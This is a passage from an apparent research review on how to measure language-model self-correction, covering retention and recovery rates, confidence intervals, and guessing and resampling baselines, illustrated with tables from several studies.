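The report should give the exact wording of every message, including any sent after a right answer. Tao and colleagues' no-signal prompt asked models to agree or disagree with an earlier answer. When they reran a film-review rating task with a prompt that allowed changes only for a specific error, the models revised far less often and lost less accuracy.

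Feedback is more likely to leak the answer when it contains more than a fixed verdict. Yen and colleagues also tested messages that showed the expected output of up to two failed tests, and they note that scores with such feedback measure success when the model can see part of the grading. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, had models write hints for themselves while seeing the right answer. A filter rejected any hint that contained the answer, and after three failed attempts the script masked the answer instead. They acknowledge that subtler clues could still get through. Leaks are easier to check for in a verdict-only test because every feedback message should be identical. A search of the saved transcripts should find no other feedback, such as stray error output from the checker.

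## Scoring recovery and retention separately

When a script records whether each answer was correct before and after revision, the questions fall into four groups. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the four counts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that revised its answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems without an oracle.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
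|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

The retention rate, the share of initially right answers that stay right, is 186 out of 230, or 80.9%. The recovery rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become right, is 381 out of 1,089, or 35.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but that overall rise doesn't show that 44 of the initially right answers, almost one in five, became wrong.

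### The accuracy formula

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the retention rate and c the recovery rate. (The formula for the baker's problem called the recovery rate R and used c for only one part of it.) Out of N questions, aN start right, and a share r of those stay right. The other (1 − a)N start wrong, and a share c of those become right. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

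final accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·c.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives 0.174 × 0.809 + 0.826 × 0.350 = 0.430. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, calling r the "Confidence Level" and c the "Critique Score". In their test, the older Llama-3-8B answered 71.0% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first try. The 17.4% in Zhang's test therefore probably reflects the prompt or answer format more than arithmetic ability, and some of the 381 recoveries may have fixed formatting or prompt-related problems rather than arithmetic errors.

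Subtracting a from both sides gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)·c − a·(1 − r). Revision helps only if c is greater than (1 − r) × a/(1 − a). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this threshold rises steeply with a, since a/(1 − a) is 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. Suppose two models keep 97% of their right answers and recover 40% of their wrong ones. The model that starts at 75% gains almost 8 points, while the one that starts at 95% loses nearly a point. So revision can lower a stronger model's accuracy even if it corrects the same share of its errors as a weaker model.

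### Loops that revise only wrong answers

A loop that stops at a right answer, and so cannot lower accuracy, forces r to equal 1. The formula becomes a + (1 − a)·c, which turns a rise in accuracy into a recovery rate:

c = (final accuracy − a) / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the normalized recovery, the accuracy gained as a share of the accuracy that was missing. It equals the recovery rate c only when the retention rate r is 1. Otherwise it is lower, because the right answers the model loses offset some of the wrong ones it corrects.

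Forcing r to 1 can also change which prompt looks best. Yang and colleagues tested three prompts for getting Llama-3-8B to revise its GSM8K answers: one repeated the question, one encouraged confidence and one encouraged criticism. The table gives the rates they measured and the accuracies calculated from them with the formula. The last column assumes a silent oracle, which sends each prompt only after wrong answers.

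| Request | Retention | Recovery | Accuracy if all answers go back | Accuracy if only wrong answers go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% | 84.0% |
| Encourages confidence | 93.5% | 32.9% | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| Encourages criticism | 77.7% | 47.9% | 69.1% | 84.9% |

The critical prompt ranks first with the oracle but last without it, so an experimenter who relied on tests with the oracle to choose a prompt for everyday use would pick the one that does the most damage.

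### Recovery rates in the 2023 results

In their labelled condition, Huang and colleagues sent only wrong answers back to the models, so we can calculate from the published accuracies how many wrong answers each model corrected within two rounds.

| Model and test | Wrong first answers | Repaired | Recovery rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 318 | 111 | 35% | 30% to 40% |
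| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | about 296 | about 170 | 57% | 52% to 63% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 74 | 3 | 4% | 1% to 11% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 9 | 4 | 44% | 19% to 73% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 36 | 7 | 19% | 10% to 35% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 51 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 32% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points and GPT-4 gained only 2, but GPT-4 corrected a larger share of its errors. That comparison is unreliable because GPT-4's rate is based on only nine questions. The 57% recovery rate on CommonSenseQA also calls for caution, because two random guesses among the four remaining options would recover half of the wrong answers on average.

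The intervals in the last column show how much each rate could have shifted by chance, depending on which questions were sampled. If researchers drew many samples of questions and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The usual method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated data and found that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With very small samples, it can fail completely. If a model repaired none of nine errors, the method would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly.

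Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others. For a rate p based on n answers, with z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The sample size n for the recovery rate is the number of wrong first answers, regardless of how many questions the test had. If a model repairs none of nine wrong answers, the 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 30%. In Python, SciPy computes the interval for GPT-4's four repairs out of nine with `binomtest(4, 9).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`.

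Measuring a recovery rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 wrong answers. At GPT-4's error rate, getting that many would take about 2,000 questions, more than the GSM8K test set contains. Reitich stabilizes estimates from small samples by adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, which turns 4 out of 9 into 45%. But the same adjustment turns 0 repairs out of 3 into 12.5%, so a report that uses it should also give the raw counts.

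Some of GPT-4's nine errors may also be due to faults in the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 flawed questions among 300 from GSM8K. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain about 18, although models often give the expected answer to a flawed question.

Readers can learn much less from published accuracies when right answers also go back to the model. Reitich works through GPT-4's unlabelled run, in which the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 after one round. GPT-4 could have repaired none of its 9 errors and spoiled 8 right answers, or repaired all 9 and spoiled 17. Retention must therefore lie between 91% and 96%, but recovery could be anything from 0% to 100%. Calculating the exact rates requires the saved verdicts for each question.

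Recovery rates are also comparable only over the same number of rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), by the same team as *Confidence v.s. Critique*, reapplies the accuracy formula after each round and treats r and c as constant. On that assumption, GPT-3.5's 35% recovery over two rounds on GSM8K is about 19% per round. Accuracy would then converge to c/(c + 1 − r), which is 100% for any labelled loop with c above zero. Real loops are unlikely to reach 100%, because the questions still answered wrongly after several rounds tend to be the hardest.

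### Measuring both rates with an oracle

The oracle test by Tao and colleagues sends back right answers as well as wrong ones, so it yields both recovery and retention rates. In the first pass, a model or a person responds to the task without seeing an earlier response. In the second, they receive the task again with an earlier response, which they can keep or change. The five models tested were Mistral-Large, Llama-3.1-405B, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2024 or January 2025.

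The oracle experiment used 709 items from *MalAlgoQA* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2024), a set of school mathematics questions. Each question has four answer options, and each option has a rationale, a short account of the reasoning that leads to it. One question asks how many times larger a square's area becomes when its 3-inch sides grow by 3 inches. The right answer is 4, and the rationale for the wrong answer 2 is that the student compared the side lengths instead of the areas. Tao and colleagues gave the model one selected answer, which might be wrong, and asked which of the four rationales fit it. The model is matching an explanation to an answer, so its recovery rate may not carry over to solving the problem itself.

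When the model's answer was wrong, it was told so and asked to "reconsider the question and provide a revised answer." When the answer was right, it received the prompt quoted earlier, which invited it to confirm or reconsider. The published rates are averages over ten runs. A model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three would have a recovery rate of 33.3%.

| Model | First-pass accuracy | Wrong first answers, approx. | Recovery rate | Rough 95% interval | Oracle's advantage over unaided revision |
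|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0% | 177 | 17.1% | 12% to 23% | 3.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 159 | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 141 | 33.4% | 26% to 42% | 7.4 points |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 82.9% | 121 | 37.2% | 29% to 46% | 6.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 37 | 41.3% | 27% to 57% | 1.1 points |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the two strongest models, Claude and DeepSeek, beat the guessing rate, GPT-4o matches it, and Mistral-Large and Llama fall well below it. The low rates for Mistral-Large and Llama are clear, which raises the question of why a model would do worse than guessing. The evidence that Claude and DeepSeek beat guessing is weaker. Both average above the 33.3% guessing rate, but their Wilson intervals, based on the approximate number of wrong answers, include it. These intervals are somewhat too wide because ten runs reduce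 the effect of chance in the models' replies, but the runs add no new questions, and DeepSeek's rate still depends on about 37 questions.

Claude kept 97.3% of its right answers, so the formula gives 0.829 × 0.973 + 0.171 × 0.372 ≈ 0.870. The reported accuracy is 0.872, and rounding and averaging could account for the difference. Treating this as a loop with r = 1 would give a normalized recovery of 25% instead of the true 37.2%.

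### How much comes from leaving right answers alone

In the second pass, Claude's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.7% without the oracle and rose to 87.2% with it, a difference of 6.5 points. About a third of that difference, 2.2 points, could have been obtained without an oracle by not asking Claude to revise. The same calculation gives about a third for Llama, a quarter for Mistral-Large and a seventh for GPT-4o.

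The oracle's advantage has two sources, better retention and better recovery. With the subscript o for the oracle condition and u for unaided revision, it equals

a·(r_o − r_u) + (1 − a)·(c_o − c_u).

Tao and colleagues attribute much of the oracle's benefit to retention, especially for weaker models. They do not report r_u or c_u, however, and different values can produce the same unaided accuracy. For Claude, the possibilities look like this:

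| If unaided recovery was | Unaided retention must have been | Share of the oracle's advantage due to retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.3% | None |
| 10% | 95.3% | About 26% |
| 20% | 93.2% | About 53% |
| 30% | 91.2% | About 81% |
| 37.2%, the same as with the oracle | 89.7% | All |

For some models, the published figures do set a minimum on the share of the advantage that comes from leaving right answers alone. Even if Llama recovered nothing unaided, better recovery would explain at most 3.8 of its 5.9 points, so that share must be at least a third. For GPT-4o the minimum is about a tenth. For Mistral-Large it is zero, so the figures support the claim about weaker models for only one of the two.

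The unaided and oracle conditions may also differ in who appears to have written the earlier response, as well as in whether the model receives a verdict. The printed prompt for unaided revision describes that response as "another annotator's", while the oracle messages call it "your previous answer". *Position Matters More Than Channel* found that apparent authorship can affect how readily a model changes an answer.

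### Detection without the oracle

Tao and colleagues estimated detection from the unaided runs by comparing how often models changed wrong answers and right ones. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. When the models rated film reviews from 1 to 10, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so they showed little sign of detecting wrong ratings.

This ratio is not a detection rate, because a model that changes 3% of its wrong answers and 1% of its right ones has the same ratio as a model that changes 60% and 20%. The agree-or-disagree wording also affects how often models revise, so Tao and colleagues warn against treating the revision rates they measured as fixed properties of the models.

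Despite these ratios, unaided revision hardly changed accuracy on MalAlgoQA. Tao and colleagues infer that the models detect errors but do not reliably fix them. Another part of the explanation is the number of right answers at risk. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong one helps only some of the time. If a model starts at 80% accuracy and one in three changes to a wrong answer succeeds, it has to change wrong answers at 12 times the rate of right ones to break even. With a ratio of 3 or 5, this model would lose accuracy, even though the ratio is evidence that it detects errors.

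Tao and colleagues also had the models answer MalAlgoQA again without seeing their first response. For four of the five models, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after unaided revision. Claude scored 2 points lower when it revised than when it answered again.

### People and newer models

People improved under the same two-pass design without an oracle. Tao and colleagues recruited English-speaking crowdworkers in India. On MalAlgoQA, where four or five workers typically answered each item, their average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, and the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 90.3% to 97.6%. Retention cannot exceed 100%, so the average worker's gain implies a recovery rate of at least 29%. That is not far below GPT-4o's 33.4%, and the workers had to find their own mistakes. On the film reviews, the average worker's squared error fell by 17.8%, while every model's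 rose, by 5.1% to 29.2%.

The workers were not experts, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that experts might revise differently. The study gives no oracle result for people, so it cannot show whether their advantage over the models is in noticing errors or repairing them.

In an appendix, Tao and colleagues repeated the unaided MalAlgoQA test five times with two newer models. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. They did not run the oracle condition on either model. GPT-5-mini would have had only about 23 wrong answers to correct, too few to tell a recovery rate of 33% from one of 50%.

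## Comparing correction with guessing and resampling

A model can raise its score under an oracle without correcting anything. If it discards each rejected answer and tries the question again from scratch, some of its new answers will be right, provided they vary. The oracle accepts any correct answer and ends the loop, so accuracy cannot fall. A recovery rate above zero therefore does not show that the model used its failed attempt, or even the information that the attempt had failed. It could show this only if it were higher than the rate that guessing or starting over would achieve with the same number of tries and the same oracle.

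### Guessing among the options

On a multiple-choice question, elimination alone can produce a recovery. After a wrong answer to a question with m options, m − 1 remain, and a blind guess among them is right with probability 1/(m − 1). If that guess fails, the next one is right with probability 1/(m − 2). But the guesser needs it in only (m − 2)/(m − 1) of cases, so it also adds 1/(m − 1) to the total, as does every later guess. After t guesses without repeats, the recovery rate is

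t/(m − 1).

| Options per question | One guess | Two guesses | Three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | – | – |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 11% | 22% | 33% |

Tao and colleagues judged their models against the success rate of one random guess on four-option questions. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. They still used correctness labels to decide when to stop, but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

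| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| Self-correction with labels, two rounds | 89.7 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing with labels, two rounds | 87.9 | 91.0 |
| Random guessing with labels, four rounds | 100 | 100 |

(The formula printed in that version counts one option too many and would give 85.5% for GPT-3.5 after two rounds. The published 87.9% matches t/(m − 1).)

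GPT-3.5 beat random guessing by 1.8 points (about 22 of 1,221 questions), while GPT-4 trailed it by 5.5 points (11 of 200). The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4 because the guesser always abandons a rejected answer, while GPT-4 never saw the oracle's verdict and may therefore have kept some wrong answers.

The revised paper keeps the labelled results but omits the guessing baseline, so its readers do not learn that random guesses would have beaten GPT-4. It does stress the broader requirement that researchers compare self-correction with baselines that use the same amount of inference compute.

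Blind guessing is also a weak baseline. On multiple-choice questions, a model could often beat a random guess by picking its second most likely option, without re-examining its first answer. For open questions, guessing is hardly a baseline. Huang and colleagues point out that a random number generator would eventually hit the answer to a GSM8K problem, but nobody would call that an improvement. Fresh attempts by the same model are a more demanding baseline, and they work for both kinds of question.

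### Fresh attempts at the same question

To build a resampling baseline, the experimenter sends the original question again, with no trace of the failed attempt, and has the same oracle judge the new answer. Pass@K is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of K such independent attempts. If it solves problem i with probability pᵢ each time, then

Pass@K = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K.

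In Seq@K, unlike Pass@K, the prompt for each retry includes the earlier failed attempts and the feedback on them. With one attempt and the same prompt, the two measures have the same expected value. With more attempts, Seq@K minus Pass@K is the gain or loss from including the failed attempts and feedback.

First-pass accuracy poorly predicts the success rate of fresh attempts, because the model retries only the problems it failed. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems. The model solves half of them with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.1, so its first-pass accuracy is 45%. It fails 100 of the easier problems and 450 of the harder ones. One fresh attempt at each failure solves 80 of the easier problems and 45 of the harder ones, which is 125 out of 550, or 22.7%. Resampling alone therefore raises accuracy to 57.5%, without any skill at correction.

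| Attempt | Easier problems left | Harder problems left | Solved on this attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 450 | 45.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 450 | 125 | 22.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 405 | 57 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 365 | 40 | 10.8% |

The figures in the last column fall because the problems left after each attempt are increasingly the hard ones. The model is as likely to solve a given problem on a later attempt as on the first. The first-pass accuracy of 45% can be a misleading baseline for correction. If the same model recovered 30% of its errors after a verdict, that would be well below 45% but 7 points above the rate from resampling.

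How much a fresh attempt recovers depends on how widely the success probabilities vary between problems. If a is the first-pass accuracy and Var(p) the variance of those probabilities, one fresh attempt recovers

a − Var(p)/(1 − a).

A model that solves every problem with probability 0.45 would recover 45% of its errors by starting over, while a model that only ever solves the same 45% of problems would recover none. Resampling is therefore easy to beat when a model keeps producing the same answers. GPT-4o came close to this in *VIKI-R* (2025), which tests task planning for robots. Six fresh attempts raised its success only from 18.4% to 18.7%, while six attempts with feedback after each failure reached 22.3%.

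The experimenter therefore has to draw fresh attempts, because the baseline cannot be calculated from first-pass accuracy alone. If c of the n saved attempts at a problem are right, the estimated Pass@K for that problem is 1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of n. This estimate can be noisy for hard problems. Li and Li drew 640 proofs per problem to estimate Pass@64, so a single success makes the estimate for that problem 10%. When they repeated the procedure on the same 11 problems, the average estimate fell from 67.1% to 62.8%.

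Huang and colleagues did not test oracle-judged resampling on GSM8K, but another of their experiments gives a rough minimum for its accuracy. They drew three answers per question from an earlier release of GPT-3.5 and took the most common one, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5% without labels. Whenever the chosen answer is right, at least one of the three is right, so an oracle picking from the same answers would have scored at least 82.5%. The self-correction loop that used labels also allowed three answers, and it gained 8.4 points. Resampling with an oracle might have produced at least 5.8 points of such a gain, and possibly all of it, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different releases of GPT-3.5.

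### Early comparisons in code and planning

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with independent sampling at the same total number of programs, counting both first attempts and repairs. The models received an error message from the tests, rather than only a pass or fail verdict, and explained the fault before rewriting the program.

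GPT-4 did better when it started from many different programs than when it repeatedly repaired a few. On 300 problems from the APPS programming benchmark, it did 1.05 times as well as resampling when it wrote ten first attempts and one repair of each, for up to 20 programs. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, for up to 22 programs, it did 0.97 times as well.

Olausson and colleagues also explain why a high repair rate can be misleading. Stronger models repair more of their failures on easier tasks, but they are also more likely to solve those tasks with a fresh program, so it is hard to predict which rate will be higher. In a smaller experiment on 40 faulty programs, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers wrote the explanations instead of GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 could fix more programs than it could diagnose.

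Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) included a bare verdict as one condition in their study of GPT-4, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves to rearrange some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task in disguised wording. These problems have many possible answers, so ruling one out reveals little about which is correct.

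An outside program checked each answer. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4 was given its earlier attempts along with either a bare verdict or a description of the first error, for up to 15 rounds. In the resampling condition, GPT-4 was given the original question each time. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Task | One attempt | Verdict only | First error described | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
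|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Over all four tasks, GPT-4 solved 65 of 400 problems in one attempt, 144 when it corrected its answers using the oracle's verdicts, and 145 with 15 fresh attempts. Without the resampling results, the verdicts would seem to have more than doubled the number of problems it solved.

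Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback made little difference. That fits three of the tasks but not Blocksworld, where describing the first error to GPT-4 raised its success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the rate for even 25 fresh attempts. Telling it only that its plan had failed did not beat resampling on that task.

Taking the most common of 15 answers, without the oracle, solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems, compared with 28% when the oracle could pick out any right answer among 15. Majority voting is therefore too weak a baseline for an oracle test. A correction loop could beat it just because the oracle accepts a rare right answer that a vote would discard.

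### Verdicts and fresh attempts in newer models

In October 2026, Yen and colleagues compared Seq@K with Pass@K, using 16 models and seven sets of tasks. After a failure, a model received either oracle verification, meaning a bare verdict, or one of two other kinds of feedback: the checker's own output, such as details of failed tests, or a critique written by a language model.

In the coding comparison, four models had up to five attempts at each of 45 tasks from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro. Each task requires a simple function and a harder one that builds on it. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

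| Model and benchmark | Pass@5 | Seq@5, verdict only | Difference in points | Seq@5, failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7 | 80.7 | +17.0 | 98.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8 | 61.7 | +25.9 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MBPP Pro | 52.6 | 62.2 | +9.6 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HumanEval Pro | 25.0 | 33.3 | +8.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MBPP Pro | 59.3 | 58.5 | −0.8 | 77.0 |
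| DeepSeek V3.2, HumanEval Pro | 34.2 | 37.5 | +3.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2 | 48.1 | +2.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 45.8 |

Sonnet's gains are strong evidence that a bare verdict can do more than prompt another try. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out why its code failed. Its scores when shown the failed tests suggest another possible explanation. On HumanEval Pro, Sonnet solved 97.5% of the tasks once it could see the tests' expected results, compared with 35.8% in five fresh attempts. Many of its failures may have come from interpreting the task differently from what the tests required. Fresh attempts would tend to repeat the most natural interpretation, while a failing verdict would prompt the model to try another. The model would then be using the verdict, but more to rule out an interpretation than to find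 a bug.

The two conditions also used different prompts. Only the Seq@5 prompt mentioned the number of attempts and the feedback to come, so some of the difference in success rates could have arisen before any feedback. Comparing the success rates on the first attempt would show how much.

Verdicts made almost no difference on a test of domain reasoning, where a language model grades each answer against a list of requirements and the answer must meet all of them. Averaged over six models, Seq@5 with a bare verdict was about 1 point above Pass@5. Few answers met every requirement in either condition, so Yen and colleagues also measured partial progress. They counted how many of the first answer's failed requirements the best later answer met, pooling results from five models.

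| What the model received before later attempts | Failed requirements met later |
|---|---|
| The original task only | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and a bare verdict | 34.4% |
| Earlier answers and a critique by a model that had not seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| Earlier answers and a critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

The fresh attempts "repaired" more than a third of the failures, although the models never saw the failed answers. On its own, the 34.4% would look like substantial correction. The verdict condition did 2.1 points worse (95% interval −11.5 to +5.8), so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or a larger loss.

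A model's gain from fresh attempts is also a poor predictor of its gain from feedback. The correlation between the two was −0.08 across 26 model-benchmark pairs, none of them in coding. The gain from feedback was measured using the best feedback that gave more than a verdict of right or wrong. Fresh attempts brought no gain in 11 of the pairs, which limits what the correlation can show.

Showing a model its failed answer along with the verdict can even produce worse results than having it start over. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries at the MBPP+ programming tasks they had failed. In one condition, the model received the original prompt again. In another, it also saw its failed program and was told that the program was incorrect. Both conditions started from the same failures, so the published accuracies convert directly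 into recovery rates.

| Model size | Failed first attempts | Recovery with fresh attempts | Recovery with failed program and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 164 | 42% | 28% |
| 3 billion | 152 | 45% | 28% |
| 7 billion | 110 | 38% | 32% |

The differences are statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Showing the failed test's input, expected output and actual output did not measurably improve results over the bare notice. Verma points out that the choice of baseline matters a great deal. With test feedback, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 points higher than with no retries but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts.

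Across six configurations from two model families, the loss from seeing the failed program shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose, from 13.8 points for a model that started at 20.1% to 1.9 points for one that started at 70.9%. A gain from the same kind of message in a much stronger model, such as Sonnet 4.6, would fit this trend. But DeepSeek V3.2, which is also far larger than Verma's models, shows that strength alone does not guarantee a gain.

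Li and Li's longer runs help separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of seeing the failed attempt. On 11 hard theorems, Qwen3.6-27B reached a proof in 62.8% of runs with 64 fresh attempts. It reached one in 58.2% of runs when the prompt only said that earlier attempts had failed, and in 22.7% when the prompt showed the failed proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on its own set of 11 theorems, fell from 75.3% with fresh attempts to 24.5% when shown the failed proofs. Telling Qwen that earlier attempts had failed seems to have lowered its success rate only slightly, and most of the drop came when the prompt included the proofs.

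Revision without feedback on correctness can also do worse than resampling. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to re-answer competition mathematics problems repeatedly, without telling them whether they were right. Independent answers did better than successive ones, even when an ideal checker picked the best answer from each series.

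In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), however, feedback from a verifier beat independent restarts by about 14 points on randomly generated grids, with the same cap on rounds. In other tests in the same paper, restarts produced most of the improvement. The result varies so much between models and tasks that an experimenter cannot reuse a resampling baseline from another study.

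### Matching attempts, tokens and oracle calls

The fairest comparison uses both a revision and a fresh attempt for each question the model first answered wrongly. The fresh attempt must be a new sample, since the original answer is already known to be wrong. Both should use the same temperature, set above zero so that fresh attempts vary. Verma took one first answer at temperature 0 and ran every kind of retry at 0.8.

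Pairing the attempts also allows a more sensitive statistical test, which counts only the questions where the two methods' outcomes differ, since the others do not help to rank them. Suppose that revision solves 30 of 100 failed questions, a fresh attempt solves 23, and both solve 18 of the same questions. Revision alone then solves 12, and the fresh attempt alone solves 5. Under McNemar's exact test, which Verma used, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time if the methods were equally good. The 7-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that revision is better.

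For a question about correction, the natural quantity to hold equal is the number of answers submitted to the oracle. A loop with a first answer and two revisions should be compared with three independent answers, each judged once. This also equalises the oracle calls. Extra calls would be an advantage, since each verdict can rule out an option and each submission gives an imperfect checker another chance to accept a flawed solution. The oracle runs of Samanta and colleagues lack such a baseline.

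Correction can use much more compute than resampling to produce the same number of answers. In Huang and colleagues' loop, three answers take five calls to the model, because each revision needs a critique first. The model also has to read the growing transcript for each revision. If a question has 100 tokens and each answer has 500, then, ignoring the short feedback messages, five fresh attempts read 500 tokens and write 2,500. Five successive attempts write the same amount but read 5,500, because the model rereads the question and all earlier answers each time. The total is 8,000 tokens, enough for 13 fresh attempts.

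Researchers can count tokens in several ways. Olausson and colleagues use a measure called pass@t, which plots success against the number of tokens the model writes, including its explanations. The main trends in their results stayed the same under this measure. Li and Li counted the tokens the model read, the tokens it wrote, and the total. When Qwen was given failed proofs and error messages, it read an average of 9,144 tokens per attempt and wrote 1,640, compared with 115 and 2,696 for a fresh attempt.

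| Budget for Qwen | Revision minus fresh attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts | −18.3 points | −41.8 to +5.3 |
| 200,000 tokens read and written | −25.9 points | −50.4 to −2.4 |
| 20,000 tokens written | −0.4 points | −19.2 to +17.7 |

Revision compares best when only written tokens are counted, and even then it at best ties with fresh attempts. A limit on total tokens favours fresh attempts but gives them many more oracle calls. In these runs, 200,000 tokens were enough for about 71 fresh proofs but only about 20 revised ones. The extra calls are harmless with Lean's strict checker, but on a four-option question they would reveal the answer by elimination. An experimenter studying correction should therefore match the number of answers and oracle calls first, and report token use separately for readers who want to compare efficiency.

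Averages can hide repairs that are visible in the results for single problems. If a model fails a problem in hundreds of fresh attempts but solves it in several revision runs, luck is an unlikely explanation. Li and Li saw isolated gains of this sort, including on a problem from the 1963 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the model had error messages as well as its failed proofs, and revision still did worse than resampling overall.

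## Why models repeat answers they are told are wrong

In the oracle test by Tao and colleagues, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected about 17% of their wrong answers on four-option questions. Guessing at random among the other three options would have corrected 33%.

Such a low rate can arise in two ways. Let k be the share of rejected answers that the model gives again, and s the share of its changed answers that are right. Then

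recovery rate = (1 − k) × s.

If the model's changed answers are no better than guesses among the three remaining options, then s, the share of changed answers that are correct, is 1/3. A recovery rate of 17% then means that the model repeated about half of its rejected answers. If the model never repeats an answer, s must be 17%, so its second choice is usually also wrong. The recovery rate is consistent with both cases, so a study of persistence should also report k, the share of rejected answers that the model repeats.

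### Five explanations

A model may repeat a rejected answer for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once.

| Explanation | Why the answer comes back | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wrong belief | The model gives the wrong answer a high probability whenever it reads the question | Repeats continue when the failed attempt is hidden, and are most common where the model was most confident |
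| Copying | Text already in view makes the same text more likely | Repeats drop when the attempt is out of view, and hardly depend on the message |
| Distrust of the verdict | The model treats "incorrect" as weak evidence | Repeats drop when the verdict has a more reliable source, and right answers survive a false "incorrect" |
| Missing knowledge | The model has nothing better to offer | Answers may change but stay wrong, and an explanation helps more than a verdict |
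| Wrong label | The model is right and the answer key is wrong | Different models persist on the same questions, and a check by hand supports them |

Missing knowledge cannot explain the 17% by itself, since a model that didn't know the answer would still reach 33% if it dropped the rejected option and guessed among the rest. Wrong labels are also unlikely to explain all of it, because about half of the rejected answers would have to be correct, and the models would have to repeat every one of them.

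### Ten rounds of feedback

Jiang and colleagues gave three of Meta's Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to ten rounds to solve each problem. One version of Claude used extended thinking, meaning it reasoned at length before answering. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, a graduate-level science test) and two artificial multiplication tasks.

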